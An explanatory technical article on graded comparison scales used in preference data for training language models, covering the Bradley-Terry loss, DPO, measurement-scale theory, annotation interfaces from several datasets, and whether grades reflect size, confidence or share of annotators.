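# Graded comparison scales for preference data, and how the grades become numbers

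## Pairwise labels and the reward model they train

A graded comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt is better and by how much. To collect these comparisons, developers of language models ask annotators to read two responses side by side and pick a grade from a short list, such as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Developers then use the comparisons to train the model to write more of what annotators prefer. Training requires numbers, so developers must decide what number, if any, to assign to each grade. Several conversions exist, based on different assumptions about what annotators mean by the grades. Most modify one basic method, which uses only which response the annotator preferred.

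### Preference pairs

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. This stage, pretraining, produces a system that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with state governors, executive orders and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training after pretraining, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

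Part of that further training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response the annotator preferred. Developers collect comparisons largely because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not easily write the better one themselves. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) likewise notes that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

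In an invented example, an annotator compares two responses to the prompt "Write a two-sentence email asking Dana to move Friday's meeting to Monday." Response A is two polite sentences that ask for Monday. Response B is three paragraphs long and proposes Tuesday. The annotator marks A as much better. The label is binary if the dataset keeps only the fact that A beat B, and graded if it also keeps "much better".

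### What a reward model does

A model produces too many responses during training for annotators to read them all, so a reward model rates them instead. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the score, which should be higher for responses that annotators would prefer. Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and adding a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into the score.

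The scores have two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score, scaled by a parameter β, that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the language model as it was before RLHF. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable.

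These two uses place different demands on the scores. Write Δ for the reward difference, the score of one response minus the score of the other, positive when the preferred response scores higher. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the sign of Δ, since the top response wins by any gap. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue on similar grounds that a reward model needs to get only the order of responses right. For best-of-N that is correct. For reinforcement learning with the penalty it is not enough, because the best possible policy (the language model regarded as a rule for choosing responses) gives each response a probability proportional to

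$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the score and π_ref the reference model. It follows that a reward difference of Δ multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by exp(Δ/β). With β = 0.5, a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4 and a difference of 2 by about 55. So the size of Δ affects what the trained model writes, and information about how much better one response is could in principle be worth having.

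### The Bradley-Terry model and the binary loss

The data contain comparisons and the reward model must output scores. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength: an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. For reward models, developers write each strength as the exponential of a score, which can then be any number, positive or negative. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B becomes

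$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_A - r_B.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At Δ = 0 it gives one half.

Suppose that a partly trained reward model scores the two emails at 2.4 for A and 1.4 for B. Then Δ = 1, and the probability of the label that the annotator actually gave is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

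$$-\log \sigma(\Delta) = \log\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right).$$

This is the binary loss. For the email pair, it equals −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the reward model had scored the emails the wrong way round, with Δ = −1, the probability of the observed label would be 0.269 and the loss would be 1.313.

Sun and colleagues give one set of conditions that produces the logistic curve. Every response has a fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias and picks whichever response seems better to them. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. On this reading, the 0.731 is the share of annotators who would choose A. If the difference followed a standard normal distribution instead, the result would be an older model by the psychologist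 Louis Thurstone, and a Δ of 1 would mean a share of 0.841. A reward model therefore measures differences between responses in units of the spread of disagreement among annotators. A large Δ means that annotators would nearly all choose the same response, but it takes a further argument to show that this response is a large improvement.

### No fixed zero and no stopping point

Only the difference between the two scores enters the loss. Scores of 102.4 and 101.4 for the emails would give the same probability and the same loss as 2.4 and 1.4. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that two reward functions imply exactly the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Because that amount can vary from prompt to prompt, a score of 2.4 for an email and 1.9 for an answer about tomato plants do not show that the email is better. Each comparison is between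 responses to the same prompt, so the labels don't relate the two scores. Developers often shift the scores to average zero, which is a convention and adds no information.

The binary loss also has no minimum at any finite Δ, because its slope, −(1 − σ(Δ)), approaches zero as Δ grows but never reaches it.

| Δ | Probability of the observed label | Loss | Size of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
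| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

With a single label recording that A beat B, increasing Δ thus always lowers the loss, however large Δ already is. If four annotators judged the emails and one preferred B, the average loss would instead be lowest at Δ = log 3, or about 1.10, where σ(Δ) = 0.75. More generally, *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that minimising the loss means matching the predicted win probabilities to the win rates in the data. With one label, the observed win rate is 100 per cent, which no finite Δ predicts. Having only one label is usual, and Sun and colleagues point out that preference datasets typically compare each response with one other response, once.

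In practice Δ stays finite. One network scores every response, so a change that raises Δ on the email pair also moves the scores of similar responses in other pairs, and some of those pairs have labels that push the scores in the opposite direction. Developers also stop training early. Lambert says the most common practice is a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. Some researchers change the objective as well. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and adds a penalty that puts the optimum at a finite value. The annotator's label records only which email was preferred, so the size of the final Δ depends on the other pairs in the dataset, the length of training and any such penalty.

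### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model on preference pairs directly. It starts from the formula above for the best policy under a given reward and solves it for the reward. The result is β times the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the policy gives the response divided by the probability that the reference model gives it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses and cancels in the difference. What remains is

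$$\Delta = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_B \mid x)},$$

and DPO minimises −log σ(Δ) with this Δ. Suppose β = 0.1, and training has so far raised the log-probability of email A by 6 and lowered that of email B by 4. Then Δ = 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1, and the loss is again 0.313. The slope is the same function of Δ as before, so a single binary label again favours an ever larger gap, now between the probabilities of two texts. Most of what holds for the loss of a reward model carries over to DPO for this reason, including most ways of adding a grade to it. So does the underlying assumption. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, observe that RLHF treats preferences between pairs as if a separate reward for each response could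 replace them, and DPO drops the separate reward model without dropping that substitution.

### What a list of grades guarantees

A grade needs a numerical value before it can enter any of these formulas, and what that value can mean depends on the type of scale. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale the numbers give only an order, so any renumbering that keeps the order is as good as the original. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who finished ahead of whom but not by how much. On an interval scale equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured, but the zero is arbitrary. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true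 zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, as it does for weight in kilograms. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal, meaning that one can compare the sizes of the amounts they record.

A list of grades is only guaranteed to form an ordinal scale. "Much better" is stronger than "better", and "better" is stronger than "slightly better", but the wording doesn't specify how far apart they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives a similar example, in which surveys ask people how strongly they agree with a statement on a scale from 1 to 7. There is no evident reason to think that the steps from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 reflect equal increases in strength of opinion.

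This limitation matters whenever someone averages the grades. Suppose one annotator grades a pair "slightly better" and another grades it "much better", while both grade a second pair "better". If "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are coded as 1, 2 and 3, both pairs average 2. If the codes are 1, 2 and 10, the first pair averages 5.5 and looks far stronger than the second. If they are 1, 2 and 2.5, it averages 1.75 and looks weaker. All three codings preserve the order of the grades, so the order alone cannot show which pair has the stronger preference. Stevens accepted that averaging ordinal data often leads to useful results, but warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Whether equal spacing is a good enough approximation for preference grades is an empirical question.

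The reward difference Δ, by contrast, is cardinal if the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold. It has a true zero, where annotators split evenly, and a Δ of 2 means twice the log-odds of a Δ of 1. The grade gives the rank of the gap between two emails and Δ gives its amount, but the annotator's instructions don't have to connect the two.

The binary loss depends only on Δ, not on the grade, so at Δ = 1 the email pair contributes a loss of 0.313 whether the annotator chose "slightly better" or "much better". In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains this way, reducing graded comparisons to a preferred and a rejected response. Keeping the grade requires changing the loss and deciding where "much better" should enter it and as what number.

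## The scales annotators are given

The meaning of "better" on a graded scale depends partly on the other grades available. On some scales it is the weakest grade an annotator can give to a winner, and on others it is the middle of three. For one of the best-known datasets, annotators rated how confident they were rather than how large the difference was.

### Scored comparisons before language models

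Graded comparisons are much older than language models. In *An Analysis of Variance for Paired Comparisons* (1952), Henry Scheffé showed how to analyse data from judges who compare two products on a seven-point scale. The middle point means no preference, and points further from it mean stronger preferences. Scheffé scored the answers from −3 to 3 and gave a test for whether a single value per product could account for the average scores. If it can, and A beats B by 1 point on average and B beats C by 1, then A should beat C by 2. He called this property subtractivity.

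Reward models rest on a similar assumption, since Δ is one score minus another. But Scheffé applied the assumption to the grades themselves, so he had to assume they were equally spaced.

Telephone engineers use almost the same scale. It appears in Recommendation P.800 (1996), the International Telecommunication Union's standard for listening tests of speech quality. In a comparison category rating test, listeners hear a speech sample twice, once as recorded and once after it has passed through the system under test. They grade the second version against the first as "much better", "better", "slightly better", "about the same", "slightly worse", "worse" or "much worse". Experimenters score these grades from 3 to −3 and average the scores. A listener who prefers the first version has to call the second one worse, whereas on most scales for language models the annotator names the better response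 in either case.

### Video clips, summaries and web answers

Early work on training from human comparisons often didn't record how strongly annotators preferred one option. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players. Contractors watched two one- to two-second clips and pressed the left or right arrow key to choose the better one. The up key meant "tie", for clips that looked about the same, and the down key meant "can't tell", for clips that a contractor didn't understand or found hard to evaluate. The team treated ties as an even split between the two clips in training and left out the "can't tell" pairs. Contractors took three to five seconds on the average pair. They were also given explicit criteria. For one of the robots, they judged clips first by movement to the right, then by height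 if the clips were roughly equal.

Text takes longer to judge, and the scales for it became finer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), labelers compared two summaries of a Reddit post and used a nine-point scale to rate their confidence that one was better. They first read the summaries without the post and wrote down their interpretations, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had already read the post. The team trained its reward model with the ordinary binary loss, so the labelers' degree of confidence did not affect the size of any label.

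In *WebGPT*, Nakano and colleagues (2021) trained a model to search the web and answer questions with references. Their annotators chose between "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better" and "B much better". A comparison took about ten minutes on average. For training, the team merged "much better" with "better" and treated "equally good" as a 50 per cent label.

### Chat assistants

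*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how crowdworkers compared responses for Anthropic's early chat models. Each worker wrote a message to the model, compared two responses, and continued the conversation from the one they chose. Lambert describes the scale as having eight points, four on each side and none in the middle. Workers who found the two responses equally helpful or unhelpful were told to choose a button near the middle, "the small A or small B", which suggests that the size of the letter showed the strength of the preference.

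The team then dropped every comparison with the weakest grade, so the two middle buttons were in effect a tie option. It treated comparisons with any of the other three strengths on each side as binary labels of equal weight. In a second version of the task, workers tried to make the model misbehave and picked the more harmful response, so a strong grade meant that the chosen response was much more harmful.

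In the later phase of the collection, some workers could also edit a response. The team assumed that the edit was an improvement and stored a comparison between the edited version and the original, in place of the worker's comparison of the two original responses. A comparison made this way records which version is better, but not a grade. Bai and colleagues estimate that editing affected less than 10% of the data from that phase.

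In *Llama 2*, Touvron and colleagues (2023) at Meta had annotators first choose a response and then grade their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Four strengths for either response give eight grades, the same number as in Anthropic's scale, but here each strength has a name. Meta also used the grade to set a margin in the reward model's loss.

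*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) kept four strengths and changed the last one to "marginally better". It also made editing a regular step, in which annotators could improve the response they preferred. Some prompts therefore have three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. For training, Meta kept only pairs with one of the two strongest grades and dropped the margin.

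NVIDIA's scale is the most fully documented of these. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators chose from six statements, which said that one response was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. The choices were scored −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, with negative numbers favouring Response 1. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. Wang and colleagues left out an "equally good" option to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences, an idea they credit to Anthropic and Llama 2. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) extends the data to more kinds of task and more languages, and again records preferences on a range from −3 to 3.

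Because the scale has no 0, the two "slightly better" grades are 2 points apart, while neighbouring grades on the same side are 1 point apart. This matters when averaging scores. If one annotator slightly prefers Response 1 and another slightly prefers Response 2, the average is 0, which neither could have chosen.

### Public votes and verdicts from models

Much comparison data now comes from evaluations meant to rank models. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors give two anonymous models a prompt and vote on the responses. Its original buttons were "A is better", "B is better", "Tie" and "Both are bad". With "Both are bad", voters can distinguish two useless responses from two good ones, which they couldn't do with "Tie" alone.

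Language models can also act as the judge. In Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts from Arena, a judge model compares two responses and ends with one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, the two are tied, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better. Developers often write these as A>>B, A>B, A=B, B>A and B>>A.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, gives annotators much the same five options. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they favoured the same response 68.0% of the time. The "slightly better" answers were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested models only on pairs graded "much better".

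The table shows the number of ordered grades on each scale, including a tie if the scale has one. Options for unusable pairs appear after a plus sign.

| Scale | Levels | Wording | Tie allowed | Use of the grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P.800 | 7 | Much better, better, slightly better, about the same, slightly worse, worse, much worse | Yes | Average score; no training |
| Christiano and colleagues | 3 + 1 | Left, right, tie; can't tell | Yes | Ties as 50/50; "can't tell" left out |
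| Stiennon and colleagues | 9 | Confidence that one summary is better | Labelers could express indifference | Binary label |
| *WebGPT* | 5 | Much better, better, equally good | Yes | Two strengths merged; ties as 50/50 |
| Bai and colleagues | 8 | Letters A and B, smaller near the middle | No | Weakest grade dropped; the rest binary |
| Llama 2 | 8 | Significantly better, better, slightly better, negligibly better / unsure | No | Margin |
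| Llama 3 | 8 | Significantly better, better, slightly better, marginally better | No | Two strongest grades only |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 6 + 1 | Much better, better, slightly better; neither response is valid | No | Binary loss, margin and weight compared |
| Arena | 3 + 1 | A is better, B is better, tie; both are bad | Yes | Ranking of models |
| Arena-Hard | 5 | Significantly better, slightly better, tie | Yes | Ranking of models |
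| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 5 | Much better, slightly better, about the same | Yes | Tests on "much better" pairs only |

These designs differ in several ways, as do their tasks and annotators, so we can learn little about any single design choice by comparing the resulting datasets. Lambert describes interface design as more of an art than a science, because researchers have not closely studied how small changes affect what people do. The evidence on the choices below is mostly indirect.

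### Words at every point or only some

Three of the scales in the table have five levels, but the levels don't mean the same thing. Suppose an annotator thinks that A is moderately better than B. On the *WebGPT* scale, the natural answer is "A better". On the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* scale, the annotator has to round down to "slightly better" or up to "much better". The fourth level therefore covers small and moderate differences in *WebGPT*, but perhaps only small ones in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Merging such datasets by level number treats these as the same grade.

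A scale without words at the intermediate points leaves even more to the annotator's judgment. If the buttons are letters of different sizes, two people can agree completely about the emails to Dana and still press different ones, because the scale doesn't define how large a difference deserves the second-largest A. Labels in words reduce this ambiguity but don't remove it. Instructions can reduce it further with examples of pairs that deserve each grade. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators both guidelines and examples for the preference ranking.

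Labeling every point in words helps developers choose numbers for the grades. They can at least judge whether a number fits "slightly better", whereas a point marked only by the third-largest letter has no description to compare with the number.

### Strength or confidence

Strength and confidence often go together, because large differences are easier to see, but ordinary comparisons can have one without the other. If two emails are identical except for a typo in one, an annotator can be certain which is better and still think the difference is tiny. When two long answers give opposite advice about a tax form, one may be far better than the other, but an annotator who doesn't know tax law can't tell which.

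One argument for asking labelers how confident they are is that researchers can check their answers. Stiennon and colleagues set a threshold on the scale for each labeler, above which they expected that person's labels to agree with the researchers' own 80% of the time on average. The thresholds were individual because different people can mean different things by the same number of points. The researchers used only labels above these thresholds when choosing between reward models.

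Applying the same filter to the training data made the reward model worse, because low-confidence labels still improved it, though less than high-confidence ones did. Anthropic and Meta, by contrast, chose to discard their weakest grades. The results may not conflict, since the pairs at the low end of a confidence scale can differ from those at the low end of a strength scale. An annotator could give a weak strength grade after looking carefully and finding the responses almost equally good.

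Llama 2's weakest grade, "negligibly better / unsure", combines the size of the difference with the annotator's confidence. It fits both the typo and the tax advice. Assigning that grade a small number assumes a small difference in both cases, which could be badly wrong for the tax advice. Asking annotators about size and confidence separately, on the same pairs, would show how often this happens.

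### What annotators do before they compare

NVIDIA's annotators rated each of the two responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before comparing them. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores, and 93.4% of the strong preferences coincided with a difference of 3 or 4 points.

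Two explanations fit these figures. Ratings and comparisons may measure the same thing, or annotators who have just rated one response 4 and the other 1 may feel bound to say "much better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lends some support to the second explanation by arguing that annotators sometimes have weak preferences, or none, before the task, and that the task itself can shape their answers. A researcher could test the two explanations by having some annotators rate the responses before comparing them and others only compare them.

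The comparison captures preferences that the ratings miss. When two responses had equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. On a five-point scale, two responses can both deserve a 3 even though one is visibly better. Wang and colleagues also found in early experiments that preferences computed from the ratings were comparatively poor training data for Bradley-Terry reward models. They suspect that people who rate responses one at a time don't think about how the responses rank.

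The *WebGPT* procedure was longer. Annotators read the question and the first answer, rated how trustworthy its references were, and marked how well each claim was supported. They repeated this for the second answer, compared the two on several narrower points, such as coherence and unsupported information, and finally graded overall usefulness. Nakano and colleagues wanted to reduce noise by making the comparison as unambiguous as possible. They used only the final grade for training. Training the reward model to also predict some of the other judgments did not significantly improve its accuracy.

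For most of the project, annotators had to complete the full procedure in only 10% of tasks. In the other 90%, they could skip everything except the final grade. If the team assigned the compulsory tasks at random, comparing the final grades from the two groups would show whether the earlier steps change them.

An annotator may also write the prompt before comparing responses. Anthropic's workers judged responses to their own messages, so they knew exactly what they had wanted, but they may also have favoured responses that agreed with them. Lambert lists it as an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and compare the responses.

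### Written reasons

Wang and colleagues required a written justification with each preference, while *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made notes optional. Written reasons make a dataset easier to interpret, and having to explain a choice might make annotators more careful. But writing them takes time, which can make response times less informative. *ResponseRank* (2025) tried to infer the strength of preferences from how quickly annotators answered, assuming that obvious choices are faster. This worked poorly on MultiPref, a dataset whose annotators also stated the strength of their preferences and justified them. According to the paper, the extra questions likely lengthened the response times and hid the effect of preference strength.

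Wang and colleagues used NVIDIA's data to test whether the text of the reasons helps in training. They trained a model to read both responses, write a justification and then name the winner. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a model has to pick the better of two responses. A version trained to name only the winner scored 90.0, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model built on the same base model scored 91.5. The reasons did not help as training text, at least in this form. The experiment does not test whether people grade more carefully when they have to write a reason, because all the annotators wrote one.

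### The order of the two responses

An annotator who tends to favour whichever response comes second will grade it higher than its quality warrants. P.800 deals with this by playing the processed speech first in half the trials and second in the rest. Scheffé's analysis goes further and estimates the effect of order separately.

Suppose that positive scores favour the response shown first. Email A gets an average of 1.4 when it comes first. When email B comes first, the average is −1.0, which also favours A. Then

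$$\text{preference for A} = \frac{1.4-(-1.0)}{2} = 1.2, \qquad \text{order effect} = \frac{1.4+(-1.0)}{2} = 0.2.$$

A study that always showed A first would have reported 1.4, and nothing in its data would have shown that 0.2 of that came from the order.

In NVIDIA's data, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Most of this 5.1-point gap comes from the weakest grade, which annotators gave in favour of Response 2 in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%. A slight pull towards the later response would be most likely to change the answer at this grade. However, the helpfulness ratings lean towards Response 2 by a similar amount, 39.3% to 33.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that people favour what they read last, but their data aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

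The problem is larger when a language model is the judge. Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements that put the position bias of GPT-4 and Claude as judges between 25% and 75%. Arena-Hard therefore has its judge compare each pair twice, once in each order. Doing the same with people would double the cost of every label. Randomising the order is much cheaper and stops any one model from gaining a systematic advantage, but each annotator who sees a pair once still sees it in only one order, which can decide which response the label favours when the two are close.

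## What a grade measures

"Slightly better" can describe at least three situations. The winner may be only a little better. The annotator may be unsure whether it is better. Or people in general may disagree, with a narrow majority preferring the winner. These often occur together, but each would justify a different number.

### Three readings of "slightly better"

Write d for the true difference in quality between responses A and B, positive when A is better.

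On the size reading, the annotator reports d. "Slightly better" means that d is positive and small, which justifies converting the grade to an amount, perhaps 1 point for "slightly better" and 4 for "much better". Once developers choose a unit for these points, they can require the reward difference Δ to be larger where d is larger.

On the confidence reading, the annotator reports a personal probability that d is positive. "Slightly better" might mean 0.6, whatever the size of d. Developers can check this number if they have an expert who can settle which response is better. The annotator's choice should be right for about 60% of the pairs they graded at 0.6.

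A grade can be read as the annotator's estimate of the share of some population that would choose response A over response B. "Slightly better" might mean 55%, which the Bradley-Terry model converts into a reward difference of Δ = log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. Some schemes explicitly define their grades as shares, but an annotator working alone can only guess at the share.

Confidence and share are easy to confuse because both give a number between 0.5 and 1, but they respond differently to new information. An annotator's confidence should move towards 0 or 1 after they read an expert's report on the two answers. Polling another thousand people makes the estimated share more precise, but the share may well stay at 55%.

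### Cases that pull the readings apart

The table shows four pairs for which the readings disagree.

| Pair | Size of the difference | Annotator's confidence | Share choosing the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer with and without a spelling error | Tiny | Near 1 | Near 100% |
| Accurate health information and dangerous medical advice | Very large | Near 1 | Near 100% |
| Two excellent poems in different styles | Large for every reader, but in opposite directions | Near 1 | About 50% |
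| Two proofs that the annotator can't check | Large if one of them is wrong | About 0.6 | Depends on who answers |

The first two pairs come from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), which uses them to argue that the frequency of a choice can badly misrepresent its importance. If 99% of people choose the better response in each pair, the Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs a Δ of 4.6. With β = 0.5, reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the better response by about 9,800 in each.

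That is harmless for either prompt alone, since the model should nearly always give the better response. It becomes a problem when training can't improve every response at once. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than at the start, even though the overall loss fell. Binary labels contain no information that would make training prioritize the medical correction over the spelling correction, and Whitfill and Slocum prove a general version of this claim.

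Suppose five readers of the poems choose "A much better", five choose "B much better", and all ten are certain of their own taste. The share is 50%, so Δ = 0, the same value as for two poems that nobody can tell apart. An assistant that writes for one reader at a time should treat these cases very differently, because it matters which poem the reader gets only in the first case. There is also no single d, since each reader has their own.

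The proofs are awkward in another way. Suppose the annotator suspects that one of them fails at a key step, thinks a sound proof is worth 10 points more than a broken one, and gives A a 60% chance of being the sound one. The expected difference is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2.$$

A clear but modest improvement in wording, worth exactly 2 points, has the same expected difference as the two proofs. A developer who records a 2 for both pairs can no longer tell from the grades that paying a mathematician to check would be worthwhile for the proofs but pointless for the wording. No grade on the usual scales fits the proofs well, because "slightly better" understates what is at stake and "much better" overstates what the annotator knows. Two careful annotators could reasonably choose different grades.

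### The assumption that links them

Developers could move freely between the readings if annotators noticed larger differences more reliably, and by a known amount. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models both assume this. Sun and colleagues give the general form: the probability that a label matches the true order rises with the size of the true difference, from a minimum of 0.5 towards 1. In the Bradley-Terry version,

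$$P(\text{label matches the true order}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{|d|}{s}\right),$$

where s is the amount of noise in the judgements. The formula for reward models given earlier sets s to 1. If s is known and is the same for every pair, a share of 73.1% means that d equals s, and a share of 88.1% means that d is twice as large. Confidence should rise too, because a large difference usually looks large to the person judging it.

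The formula doesn't specify where the noise comes from. The derivation given earlier relies on differences between annotators, but Sun and colleagues note that randomness in each comparison would lead to the same model. So 73.1% could mean that 731 out of 1,000 people always choose A and the rest always choose B, which is a fact about a population. It could also mean that every person chooses A on 73.1% of occasions, which is closer to a single annotator's uncertainty.

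The link fails when s varies from pair to pair. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise differ between prompts and point out that only the ratio d/s can then be inferred from choices. In an invented example, the spelling error has d = 0.5 and s = 0.1, because it is trivial but easy to see, and the medical advice has d = 5 and s = 1. In both cases, 99.3% of labels favour the better response. The proofs have the same d as the medical advice but s = 12, so only 60.3% of labels favour the better proof.

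Even with constant noise, the share of annotators who prefer one response is a poor measure of the size of the difference near the top of the curve. With s = 1, a difference of 5 produces about one dissenting label in 150, and a difference of 10 about one in 22,000. Telling these apart would take a very large number of annotators. Sun and colleagues draw a related conclusion from their error bounds, that it is better to compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

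Some failures don't depend on the value of s. The formula never gives a probability below 0.5, so it rules out mistakes that most annotators share. If a fluent but invalid proof persuades 70% of them, a larger majority would be evidence that the mistake is more persuasive. The readers of the poems would probably still disagree after reading more carefully, because none of them has missed anything.

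Whitfill and Slocum also question the logistic curve. They asked labelers how much money various improvements were worth, and the amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than in a logistic distribution, with thinner tails. This is weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry than they suggest. The model assumes a logistic spread in judgements of one pair, but the spread of amounts across thousands of pairs also depends on which pairs the researchers included.

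### Evidence that grades carry information

Annotators don't choose their grades at random, whatever they mean by them. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch of annotation and measured how often their reward models scored the annotator's choice higher. The table gives the percentages for each grade.

| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
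|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model on safety pairs | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |

At the weakest grade, both models do only slightly better than a coin toss. The simple average of the four safety figures is 72.9, but the overall figure is 64.5, which implies that weak grades were common. Accuracy also falls as the grade weakens when each model scores the other's test pairs. Training may account for part of the decline, since Meta used a loss that favored larger reward differences on pairs with stronger grades.

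All three readings predict this decline, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Small differences are hard for a model to learn. If the annotator was guessing, even a perfect model would match the label only about half the time. If people are divided, no model can tell from the text alone which side a particular annotator will take. Touvron and colleagues mention both subjectivity and nuanced details, and report that human annotators also agree more often when the responses are more distinct.

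The figures are some evidence that annotators did not use "slightly better" mainly for obvious but unimportant differences, such as typos. If they had, a competent reward model should have predicted most of those labels, but the models predicted only 61% to 66% of them.

When the same person judges a comparison twice, disagreement between people can't explain a change in the answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had first answered "much better" favoured the same response three days later in 34 of 46 cases, or 73.9%. For "slightly better" it was 17 of 29, or 58.6%. The gap of 15 points has a standard error of about 11, even if the comparisons were independent, so it is at most weak support for the confidence reading. The scale itself may also have contributed to the gap. Moving one step towards the middle from "slightly better" leads to "about the same", which counts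 as a change of side, while the same step from "much better" does not.

The correlation of 0.90 between grades and differences in helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2-Preference* is stronger evidence about size. Wang and colleagues found that slight preferences most often came with a rating difference of 1 point (58.0% of cases), while strong ones nearly always came with a difference of 3 or 4. If annotators had used "much better" to mean "certainly better", they would often have given it to pairs with similar ratings, as in the spelling example. They rarely did, which suggests that grades measure size rather than confidence, although the same people had given the ratings first.

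The overall grade doesn't fully separate the size of a preference from the share of annotators who hold it, because it combines several annotators' answers. Wang and colleagues took the three most similar grades for each pair, dropped the pair if those grades spanned more than 2 points, and rounded the average. An overall "much better" therefore requires annotators to agree and to see a large difference.

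Under the same procedure, the 2-point limit means that kept grades can favour opposite responses only if they are 1 and −1, and any such mixture has an average that rounds to 0. A non-zero overall grade therefore means that all the annotators whose grades Wang and colleagues kept had favoured the same response. This was the case for the 45.5% of equally rated pairs that still had a consistent preference.

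These pairs resemble the spelling error in that the difference is small and the annotators agreed on which response was better, although the procedure may have discarded a fourth or fifth annotator who disagreed. Conversely, in 7.4% of samples, the ratings differed by at least a point but the overall grade was 0, which Wang and colleagues say was probably because the annotators disagreed.

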